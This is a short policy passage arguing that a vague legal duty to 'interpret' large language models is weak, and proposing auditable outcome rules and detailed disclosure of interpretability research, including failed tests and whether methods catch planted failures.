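For large language models, the case against a mandate is stronger. A company could comply with a vague duty to "interpret" its model by commissioning a study of some harmless feature, and a regulator would have no agreed test for ruling the study inadequate. A better rule would require a result that an auditor can check, such as accurate reasons for rejecting an applicant, and let the company choose how to achieve it.

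When companies disclose their research, they can publicize the successes and omit the rest. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that disclosure alone would be enough to rank companies' efforts. A useful rule would therefore require each company to report the model version, the question, the method, how a simpler method performed, any failed tests, and what the company changed as a result. Lawmakers will have little reason to mandate interpretability research if several years of reports show that its findings almost never changed a decision. A mandate for a particular method becomes reasonable if independent laboratories can repeat the method and know how often it misses a planted failure.
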